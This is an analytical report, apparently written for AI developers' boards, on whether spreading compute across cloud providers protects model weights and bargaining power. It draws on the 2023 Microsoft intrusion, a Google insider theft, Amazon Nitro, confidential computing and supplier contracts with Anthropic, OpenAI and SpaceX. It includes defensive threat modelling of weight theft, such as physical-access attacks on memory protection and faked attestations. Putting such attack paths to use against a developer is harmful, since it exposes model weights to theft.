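Leaving isn't always the safest choice. A provider that has just removed an intruder may be more careful than before, and the replacement may be a smaller company that the developer hardly knows. If the yearly chance of theft is 2 percent at the old provider after repairs and 10 percent at the replacement, moving makes a theft in a given year five times as likely.

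### What contracts allow, and what regulators require of banks

Anthropic's large contracts make it hard to leave a provider quickly. The company owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments, and according to Zinner, it can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. A break-in is not necessarily a breach of contract, and even if it is, the provider can keep the contract by repairing the damage.

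None of this stops Anthropic from removing its weights from the provider's machines, but it could have to keep paying for machines it no longer uses. Its minimum payment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, more than a quarter of what it would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter rate.

SpaceX's terms are looser, but leaving would still be slow. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that, with 90 days' notice, one agreement could end in early April 2027 at the earliest and the other at the end of May. The terms that SpaceX described in June would have allowed notice from about August 2026. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, 90 days of it will cost about $9 billion.

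Banks in the European Union have stronger rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the European Union (2022) adopted for banks and other financial firms, requires that they be able to end a technology contract when there is evidence of weaknesses in how the provider manages risk, particularly in how it protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A bank therefore doesn't have to wait for a breach that the provider fails to repair. A frontier developer could ask for the same clause in its next contract, although a provider that doesn't have enough chips to meet demand may refuse.

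DORA also requires an exit strategy for any service that supports a critical function. According to a template by the compliance vendor Orbiq, the law expects a documented plan that the bank has tested sufficiently and reviews periodically, with alternative suppliers and a secure way to transfer the data. Leaving must not disrupt the bank's business or harm its clients. The law sets no single deadline, but FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* says the bank should be able to move a service within the time that the function depending on it can tolerate. It warns that a bank's lawyers often finish their part well ahead of schedule and leave the engineers with an unrealistic timetable.

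A developer's board could apply the same test. It would first set limits on how long customers can do without each model and how long the company can leave new weights with a provider it no longer trusts. The engineers would then have to show they can meet both limits, for example by moving all inference off one provider for a day. A useful report on the drill would give the share of work that moved, the time it took and the faults that appeared.

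British regulators also expect banks to plan for exit, according to Kiteworks' *Developing DORA-Compliant Exit Strategies for Banks*, a vendor's guide. Britain has a separate regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Under the plans described in the U.S. Treasury's 2023 *Cloud Report*, the government would designate these suppliers, which would then have to meet minimum resilience standards and test their services. DORA has a similar arrangement, in which European supervisors can inspect a critical provider's premises, even outside the EU. Both approaches are meant to make the provider safer, which helps a bank that can't realistically leave.

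Regulators have been lukewarm about using several clouds as a remedy. DORA allows banks to use several vendors but doesn't require it. The U.S. Treasury's report describes ways to become more resilient within one provider, such as paying for stronger uptime guarantees or spreading work over several data centers. These help with a fire or a power cut, but not if attackers control the provider's account system. The Treasury added in a press release, *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023), that the small number of cloud companies may leave banks, especially smaller ones, unable to negotiate good terms.

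A banking report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Regulator concerns about resilience and security could slow cloud adoption* is more openly skeptical. It says that using several clouds can reduce dependence on one provider "to some extent", but that banks do it mainly to get services that only one cloud offers. It also warns that software built to run on any cloud gives up much of what makes each one useful. This objection applies less to Anthropic than to a bank starting from scratch, because Anthropic has already gained much of that flexibility by building its own software for several kinds of chip.

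### Whether the threat to leave is enough

Defenders of using several providers can reply that a rehearsed exit plan is worth having even if the developer never uses it. If a provider's managers believe that a careless mistake would lose them a large customer, they have a reason to patch faster and answer awkward questions. A developer with no alternative can complain, but it can't punish the provider by leaving.

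The reply is reasonable, but minimum payments weaken it. Suppose a developer pays a provider $10 billion a year and has committed to paying at least $9 billion. If the developer leaves, the provider loses only $1 billion a year until the contract ends, and it saves money on electricity. The provider could still lose the renewal and damage its reputation with other customers, but Anthropic's contract with Amazon isn't up for renewal for almost ten years.

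The threat to leave should work best on SpaceX, whose agreements are the easiest to exit. SpaceX's largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX could hardly ignore such a loss. But Anthropic seems to depend on SpaceX at least as heavily, so SpaceX's managers may doubt that Anthropic would leave.

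A threat to leave can also backfire by giving a provider a reason to hide break-ins. If admitting one means losing the customer, the provider's managers may investigate for longer and say less, but the developer's plan to leave depends on early notice from them. A developer can reduce this temptation by committing in the contract to treat a break-in reported within a day much more leniently than one it discovers itself.

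## Testing whether one vendor's staff or culture still decides the outcome

A developer that can't quickly leave a provider depends on how well that provider's staff do their jobs and how seriously its managers take security. The argument that this dependence shrinks as the number of vendors grows is broadly true of outages but not of theft, because every vendor that holds a full copy of the weights also has employees who may be able to access it.

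### How spreading the work changes the odds

Suppose any given vendor has a 25 percent chance of having a bad security culture, and the developer can't tell from outside. If the developer uses one vendor, there is a 25 percent chance that all its work is with a bad one. Spreading the work across four vendors cuts that chance to 0.4 percent, but raises the chance that at least some of the work is with a bad vendor to 68 percent. On average, a quarter of the work is with a bad vendor either way. If all four vendors hold the same model, one bad vendor is enough to lose it.

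The number of people with access also grows. In the next table, 800 people at each vendor can reach machines that hold the weights, and each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. Both figures are invented.

| Vendors | Share of the work at each | People who can reach a model that every vendor holds | Chance that one of them steals it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 800 | 0.8% |
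| 2 | 50% | 1,600 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 33% | 2,400 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 3,200 | 3.1% |

If the developer keeps each model at only one vendor, at most 800 people can access any one model, however many vendors it uses.

Headcounts are a crude measure because culture affects what those 800 people can do. A strict vendor requires two people to approve sensitive work, keeps a record of it and removes access that nobody needs, while a lax one leaves old accounts open for years.

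### The 2023 break-in at Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed public account of a cloud vendor's culture harming its customers. The Board, a US government body with members from industry, interviewed 20 organizations and experts, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other systems check the signature and let the holder in. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government forged tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed it. The key should have worked only for personal email, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let it open business accounts too, so the group could enter almost any Exchange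 Online mailbox. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department did because its security team had written its own alert using a detailed access log that Microsoft sold as part of a premium license. The Commerce Department didn't have that license. When it asked for the log, Microsoft could supply only entries recorded after it turned the feature on, so Commerce could not fully assess what the intruders had done.

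Microsoft was also slow to correct itself. In September 2023, it published a probable explanation of how the group got the key, which involved a file saved when a system crashed. It later found no such file containing the key, and acknowledged to the Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate. It didn't publish a correction until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

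The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. One of its reasons was that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. That comparison is weaker than the Board's other reasons because it relied partly on interviews with those companies, and the Board didn't investigate a similar break-in at each.

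The intruders read email and, as far as anyone knows, did not touch machines running AI models. But every cloud customer depends on its provider's login system, and Wiz found that the stolen key could sign tokens for many other kinds of application. A second vendor would have protected only the mail a customer kept solely with that vendor, so a customer with a full copy at both companies would have gained no protection.

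*Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) reports that a former Microsoft engineer began warning in 2017 about a weakness that could expose cloud customers, and that the engineer believed managers put off fixing it because they feared losing government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness against the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, among others. This is one former employee's account of the managers' motives, but it fits the Board's finding that Microsoft had given security investment too low a priority.

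### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft started its company-wide Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's review. In *Security above all else* (2024), the company promised to put security before all other features and to base part of its senior leaders' pay on meeting security goals. TechRepublic reported that Microsoft also appointed 13 deputy security chiefs to oversee particular engineering divisions and shared functions. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says that by April 2025 the program had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* reports that the company later replaced its head of security, Charlie Bell, with Hayete Gallot.

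Microsoft's *Securing our future*, published in July 2026, has the latest results. Phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97 percent of the company's user-device pairs, and Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications. It puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7 percent. This seems similar to the separation that failed in 2023, when a key for personal accounts gave access to business accounts.

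These are large improvements if the figures are right, but Microsoft chose the measures and collected the data itself. Even high percentages can leave many openings for an attacker. For every million user-device pairs, 300 would still lack the stronger login.

The program isn't finished either. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The program had 28 objectives in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If that number hasn't changed, ten objectives are in none of those groups.

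### Microsoft's record in 2026

In September, Geller (2026) reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that Microsoft's leaders believed the overhaul was working, but outside evidence from the same year is less favorable.

In July, Wiz announced a flaw that could have compromised Microsoft and thousands of its cloud customers, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026). Wiz belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, which has a commercial interest in embarrassing Microsoft, but that doesn't make the flaw less real. *Microsoft remediates Azure flaw following attacks against Norwegian energy giants* (Jones, 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed an Azure flaw in November, after attacks on large Norwegian energy companies, but still advised customers to replace their credentials. A developer whose router holds keys to several clouds would have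 had to consider replacing all those keys.

Microsoft has also had trouble fixing flaws as fast as AI can find them. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) describes a meeting in May at which a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. In April alone, Anthropic's Mythos model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. The bug count is poor evidence of a bad culture in 2026, because the bugs may be many years old and Microsoft found them because it was looking. The speed of the repairs would be better evidence of the present culture.

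None of this establishes whether Microsoft is now more or less secure than Amazon or Google. The Board's review gave good reason in 2024 to think it was less secure. Since then Microsoft has put enormous effort into improving, and the government has dissolved the Board, so no outside body has repeated the comparison. The evidence that Microsoft is the weakest of the three is therefore old, and Microsoft's account of its recovery relies on its own figures.

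### The Google engineer who took trade secrets

A vendor with a better reputation can still employ someone who steals from it. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents covered the design of Google's TPUs and of its systems for other AI chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

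In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others. A theft is economic espionage only if the thief intends it to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the state or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding eventually wanted to make money from the Chinese government.

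Ding's punishment was light. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

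Ding stole his employer's documents, and nobody accused him of touching a customer's data. Weights would also be harder to steal this way, because they are thousands of times larger than a few thousand pages of documents and an egress limit should catch them more easily.

The timing is more worrying. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft. But Ding kept copying for almost a year, and could still download the files about 19 months after he started. He doesn't seem to have been especially skilled, either. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Since he could still do this at Google, a developer shouldn't assume that its other providers would stop a more careful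 thief.

### Who counts as an insider

Ding was clearly an insider at Google. In November 2025, Habryka started an argument over whether Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams covers teams at its own providers. The main point in that argument was whether a Google employee is also an insider at Anthropic.

Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against attackers including organized criminals, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". It excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as insiders with lasting access, or the ability to request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". A technician in a Google data center could easily have access to such systems without permission to see the weights. So if "insider" includes providers' staff, the exclusion could cover many people.

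After Jason Clinton said publicly that Anthropic protects every cloud equally, Habryka asked whether this held even if a senior executive at a provider backed the theft. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied that a May 2025 policy update addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. This is a much weaker assurance than the public one, because the exclusion narrows the promise without making theft by those insiders any harder.

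Holden Karnofsky made the same point about the exclusion, but in later replies he read the exclusion more narrowly. He said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. On that reading, Anthropic promised to stop attacks by a provider's employees who can reach the machines but aren't authorized to see the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic did have strong protection against such people, though he said the judgment wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details.

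The risk depends heavily on whether "insider" is read widely or narrowly. If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a year, the combined risk is about 2.5 percent for 2,500 people (the middle of Habryka's wider estimate) and less than 0.1 percent for 75 people (the middle of the narrower one). More insiders also increase the risk from outsiders, since criminals often get in by taking over an insider's account.

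Habryka was about 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would agree with his reading of the policy, and Karnofsky remained unconvinced. They also never settled whether someone with access to a machine, but no permission to see the weights, could copy the weights from it. That factual question matters more than the policy's wording for judging Anthropic's security. Karnofsky guessed that copying them would be quite difficult, but wasn't confident. Habryka thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could do it on a typical machine.

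### Whether a provider would try

Habryka guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and gave a 6 percent chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk. The chance of a successful theft would be lower than 6 percent, since an attempt could fail.

To show that the idea wasn't absurd, Habryka imagined a company with 30 percent of its share price dependent on having the best AI model. Suppose stealing a rival's weights made the company 10 percentage points more likely to have the best model, and the chance of getting caught was 10 percent. The expected gain would be 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft would pay in purely financial terms if getting caught cost the company less than 30 percent of its value.

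Habryka compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen's shares lost more than a third of their value within two weeks of that scandal breaking in 2015, so on Habryka's numbers the theft would have a slightly negative expected value. But Volkswagen's managers cheated anyway, which supports Habryka's broader point that executives under pressure sometimes commit crimes that a careful calculation would rule out.

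Habryka's critic on Twitter rejected this kind of calculation altogether for crimes that carry prison terms. Ding's sentence of less than a year makes prison a slightly weaker deterrent, though a court might well treat a senior executive at a trillion-dollar company more harshly. The providers also have a lot to lose as suppliers, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic.

A vendor's leaders therefore seem unlikely to order a theft. Theft by one employee, or by an outsider who has recruited or hacked one, deserves more of a board's attention, because it needs only one dishonest or careless person among thousands.

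### What Amazon's operators can reach

One participant in the discussion replied that Habryka had confused standing next to a machine with having access to it, and gave Amazon's Nitro System as an example. On an older cloud server, the provider's management software runs on the same processors as the customer's programs, and an administrator can log in to it. Nitro moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards with their own chips. The only provider software left on the main processors is a small program that keeps customers apart and has no login. Amazon's staff maintain the server through a limited set of recorded commands, none of which lets them read a customer's memory.

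Amazon hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to check these claims. NCC Group found no gap in the design that would undermine them, and no sign that an Amazon employee could log in to a server and reach a customer's data. Amazon describes a similar design for Mantle, the system that runs models in Bedrock.

This is good evidence that an Amazon administrator can't browse through Claude's weights. But NCC Group reviewed a design, and that review can't establish that every machine matches the design or that a machine's protections would hold if a skilled team took it apart. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a very long record of defeating its protections.

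Nitro also protects customers better from Amazon's operators than from Amazon as a company, because Amazon writes and approves the software on the cards. An executive who wanted the weights would need engineers to write a malicious update, reviewers to let it through, and all of them to keep quiet. That would be hard at a company with a healthy culture and easier where managers routinely overrule security staff.

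The same participant offered Nitro as an example of what any competent cloud company does. But Nitro is Amazon's design, so a board can't use a review of it to assess the designs of Anthropic's smaller suppliers. The board should ask each supplier for an equivalent.

### How confidential computing keeps a provider out

Confidential computing goes further, because it lets the developer check a machine before trusting it with anything. It works roughly like this:

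1. The chipmaker puts a secret key inside each chip and vouches for it with a certificate.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the chip signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer's own server, which holds the key to the encrypted weights, checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved.
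4. If both are right, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.
5. The machine decrypts the weights there. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to main memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

The developer now has to trust the chipmaker, its own approved software and the people who run its key server, instead of everyone who administers the machine. If that server releases keys to machines at every provider, it is a shared weakness.

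Anthropic described what it would want from such a system in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The weights and customers' requests should stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected environment. Machines should get keys only after proving what software they are running. The software that handles unencrypted data should be small, so that people can review it, and should accept only code that has been through an approved process. If the AI chips have no protections of their own, a protected program on the server's ordinary processor has to decrypt the data and pass it to a chip that the provider's administrators can't reach.

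Habryka read the paper as a sign that Anthropic's data centers didn't yet meet these requirements, since most of the requirements were not standard practice. That reading is plausible, though a company can also publish such a paper to describe a system it is already building.

### Which chips support it

Support varies by chip, which matters to Anthropic because it uses so many kinds and a thief needs only one unprotected copy.

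| Chips | Protection available | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Built in since the H100. The newer Blackwell chips also protect data moving between GPUs. | Has the developer switched it on at every provider? |
| Google TPUs | Google runs some of its own Gemini services on TPUs in a protected environment, introduced in 2025. | Does Anthropic's rented capacity have the same protection? |
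| Amazon Trainium | Amazon relies mainly on Nitro to keep its operators out. | Can the developer verify a machine itself before sending the weights? |
| AMD accelerators | AMD's ordinary server processors have long supported it. | Does the protection extend to the AI chips themselves? |

Microsoft and Google rent out protected machines with H100s. OpenAI's contract with Amazon is for Blackwell chips, which also support this protection, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI uses it.

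Relying on one company's protective hardware also gives providers a shared weakness. If someone could fake Nvidia's attestations, the developer's keys could be at risk at every provider that uses Nvidia's chips.

### What physical access can still do

University researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to defeat the memory protection in widely used Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases fake the attestation. The chipmakers replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks. Memory packaged with a GPU is harder to access, but a server with GPUs usually also depends on an ordinary processor.

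Confidential computing is still worth having. Suppose it reduces the number of people at each vendor who could steal the weights from 800 to the 50 who can spend time alone with the machines. With the earlier 1 in 100,000 chance per person, three protected vendors carry a combined risk of 0.15 percent, while a single unprotected vendor carries 0.8 percent. On these numbers, protecting the machines lowers the risk far more than reducing the number of vendors does.

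Ordinary supervision has to control the remaining 50 people. Somebody has to watch the cameras, escort the repair crews and notice if a server goes missing for an afternoon. At a rented site, those guards and supervisors usually work for the provider or for whoever manages the building. Even if no administrator can read the weights, keeping them safe can still depend on the habits of these guards and supervisors.

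### When a second vendor dilutes a bad culture and when it adds one

Adding a second vendor always reduces the effect of one vendor's bad culture on outages, provided the second has enough capacity for the work. The second vendor's effect on theft depends on what the developer sends to it and what the developer leaves with the first.

| What the developer does | Effect on theft |
|---|---|
| Gives the same models to both vendors | The new vendor adds its own risk, and the old vendor's risk remains |
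| Keeps its most valuable models at the stronger vendor only | The weaker culture can lose only the less valuable models |
| Moves every model off the weaker vendor and deletes the copies | The stronger culture replaces the weaker one |
| Uses hardware protection at both and keeps the keys itself | Each vendor adds a small risk, mostly from people who can reach the machines |

OpenAI began with Microsoft alone, so for years its security could depend entirely on Microsoft's culture. Selling the same models through Amazon and Google too makes OpenAI less vulnerable to a careless mistake that takes Azure down, but it doesn't change the risk that someone steals the models from Azure. OpenAI could protect unfinished models by training them elsewhere, but finished ones will normally be on Azure anyway.

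Anthropic started with Amazon and Google and added Microsoft later. If Habryka was right that Microsoft was the weakest of the three at that time, Anthropic exposed every model it placed there to a worse security culture. It could have limited the damage by offering only older models through Microsoft's Foundry, but that would have disappointed customers who wanted the newest.

SpaceX and the smaller companies on Anthropic's list are now the bigger unknowns. Nobody has publicly examined their security cultures as thoroughly as the Board examined Microsoft's, and about half of Anthropic's spending may already go to SpaceX. Anthropic's directors could reasonably insist on a test break-in at each of these companies before Anthropic sends it the newest weights.

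## Testing whether suppliers have less power over the developer

A provider with honest staff and excellent security can still have too much power over a developer. It can withhold capacity, raise prices, set conditions on how the developer uses its machines, demand access to the developer's technology, or end service. If both sides know that the developer has no alternative, the provider can often apply pressure without an explicit threat, for example by mentioning that chips are scarce.

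A supplier's power over a developer is a security problem because a developer under pressure may accept weaker protections. Suppose a provider refuses to let the developer's testers try to break into a new site. A developer with enough machines elsewhere can keep its weights off the site until the provider agrees, but one that needs the machines next week will probably load the weights anyway. A developer under pressure may also lose control of its models, for instance if a provider insists on keeping copies in its own accounts or on having a license to use them.

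### A simple measure of leverage

A board can estimate a supplier's leverage by multiplying two numbers:

share of capacity the supplier can withdraw × months needed to replace it

The result is the amount of work the developer would lose, in months of its total computing.

| Share the supplier can withdraw | Months to replace it | Loss, in months of total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 10.8 |
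| 25% | 12 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.3 |

Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 10.8 months of computing is worth about $36 billion and 1.5 months about $5 billion. A supplier's leverage usually falls faster than its share, because a smaller block of chips is also quicker to replace. When the share falls from 90 percent to 25 percent, a factor of 3.6, the leverage falls by a factor of 7.2.

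If the 25 percent supplier has to give three months' notice, the developer can spend those months finding a replacement, and the loss drops from 1.5 months to 0.75. The losses in the table are calculated as if all the replacement capacity arrives on the last day. If it arrives evenly over the period, the loss is half as large.

The share a supplier "can withdraw" is the hardest number to estimate. A long-term contract may bar a provider from taking machines back, but ordinary cloud terms let a provider suspend a customer immediately for reasons such as nonpayment or a security risk. A large custom contract may include a similar clause. A provider can also deliver new machines late, which hurts a fast-growing developer almost as much as losing old ones.

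A threat works only if the developer believes the supplier would carry it out, so the board should do the same calculation for the supplier. The supplier's loss is the share of its revenue that comes from the developer, multiplied by the months it would need to find another customer. A chip shortage helps the supplier in both calculations, because the developer needs longer to find replacement machines and the supplier can rent out its own again almost immediately.

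### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

When Azure was OpenAI's only cloud, Microsoft could in principle have withdrawn all of OpenAI's rented capacity. If OpenAI had needed a year to replace it, Microsoft's leverage would have been 12 months, the most any supplier could have under that assumption.

Being OpenAI's only cloud provider gave Microsoft a strong position against OpenAI's board in November 2023, even though Microsoft withdrew nothing. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The offer was credible partly because Microsoft already had the computers and a license to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there.

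Since then, Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights in stages, and OpenAI can buy computing and sell its models elsewhere. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That sum may cover more than computing, and it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's capacity Microsoft could withdraw. If Microsoft supplied half of OpenAI's capacity and OpenAI needed nine months to replace it, Microsoft's leverage would be 4.5 months. That is far below 12 months, but three times the leverage of the 25 percent supplier in the table.

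Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. Bishop notes that the $10 billion was about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, and more than it made from Xbox. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to this one customer. Losing OpenAI would therefore embarrass Microsoft's managers, who have spent years telling investors about the growth of AI. But OpenAI would suffer much more from a sudden break than Microsoft, which would lose less than three weeks' worth of its total revenue even if it took six months to rent the machines to somebody else.

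OpenAI also made a concession to end Microsoft's right of first refusal, promising in the same agreement to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the revised terms also let Microsoft compete directly with OpenAI. By July, Microsoft was using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026).

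So the two companies need each other less than they did. OpenAI can better withstand a threat from Microsoft, but Microsoft also has less to lose by making one. Adding cloud providers also doesn't end Microsoft's license, which gives it access to OpenAI's models until 2032.

### What suppliers gain as investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to Anthropic, own shares in it, use its models and sell competing ones. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies could put their own computing needs first and "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. For example, if a provider sees Anthropic reserve a large block of training capacity for the spring, it can guess roughly when Anthropic's next model will appear.

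Using several providers gives each one a smaller part of this picture, but it also gives more rivals a part. Having several providers helps only somewhat against rationing. If Amazon alone runs short and serves itself first, Anthropic can use more of Google's machines. In a general shortage, Google and Microsoft will be tempted to serve themselves first too.

Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money, on terms that encourage it to keep buying from them. Zinner describes the main arrangements:

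| Investor | What it has put in | What it may still provide | Terms that matter for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $5.0 billion of shares under an April 2026 agreement, and $6.2 billion in older interest-free loans | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Each step becomes available as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones in its commercial agreements with Amazon |
| Google | About $10.0 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement | Up to $20 billion, until December 2030 | Depends on conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties and on revenue targets |

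Amazon's terms give it the most leverage. If Anthropic moved work away from Amazon and missed a milestone, it could lose access to $5 billion as well as the machines. Amazon can also collect on the old loans by reducing what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. The leverage measure covers only computing, so a board should add any financing that the same supplier could withhold.

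The investors have little formal control, however. Amazon can make some decisions expensive for Anthropic, but it can't outvote the company's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that has no votes except where the law requires them. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the directors. The agreements also cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but these caps give Anthropic little protection because each investor can waive its own.

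Owning shares in the developer also gives a supplier a reason to treat it well. If Amazon held the full 12 percent and its rationing cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Amazon would lose $12 billion on its shares. It might still accept that loss if it could earn more from the chips elsewhere or if its own models gained enough from Anthropic's trouble.

SpaceX makes the Grok models, so all four of Anthropic's largest computing suppliers are also its rivals. Adding a supplier that has no models of its own would make Anthropic more independent than adding a fifth rival. Some of the smaller cloud companies are suppliers of this kind, and the partners that build Anthropic's dedicated sites may be too. They have weaknesses, such as unproven security and shaky financing, but they would gain nothing if Claude fell behind.

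### Whether SpaceX can take its capacity back

SpaceX can take back its capacity for any reason with 90 days' notice once the contracts' initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceX told US regulators that each side can cancel "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that his company, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

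Soon after the companies announced the deal, Musk also claimed on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release didn't mention this condition and that it may not be in the contract. SpaceX will soon be able to cancel without giving a reason, so the condition, if it is in the contract, matters mainly because it could let SpaceX act faster.

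The measure can be used to estimate how much the notice period protects Anthropic. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's capacity is probably smaller than its share of the bill. Suppose SpaceX provides a third of the capacity, and Anthropic would need nine months to replace it. If SpaceX could reclaim the machines without notice, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of three months of its total computing. With 90 days' notice, it would lose two months' worth.

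Nine months may be optimistic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of its $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments by September 2027. Much of the capacity that could replace SpaceX's will therefore arrive, if at all, well after SpaceX could leave. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in its second-quarter report that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The contract was then worth $1.25 billion a month. It will reach about $3.1 billion, and scaling the estimate in proportion would give roughly $7 billion to $12 billion.

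PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 because of the SpaceX deal, even though it noted that SpaceX is a direct competitor. The higher score makes sense if the main danger is that Amazon or Google will use their position as suppliers to pressure Anthropic. But Anthropic reduced that danger by relying heavily on SpaceX, which can withdraw much more easily than Amazon or Google can.

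SpaceX's incentives to end its contract with Anthropic are mixed. It rented out its Colossus 1 data center after having trouble connecting the site to its others, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), so it may not want that site back for Grok. But the contract also covers part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 in May, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). SpaceX also told regulators that the shortage would make it easy to rent the capacity to other customers.

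In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that the opposite might well happen. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) also reports that Musk hopes to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027, nearly six times what SpaceX had running in September. If SpaceX builds even half of that, it will be less likely to need the machines Anthropic rents for Grok, and it will have more need of a customer who can pay for them. Losing Anthropic would then cost SpaceX more, though it could still find another tenant if capacity is short.

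### Orders that several providers can't soften

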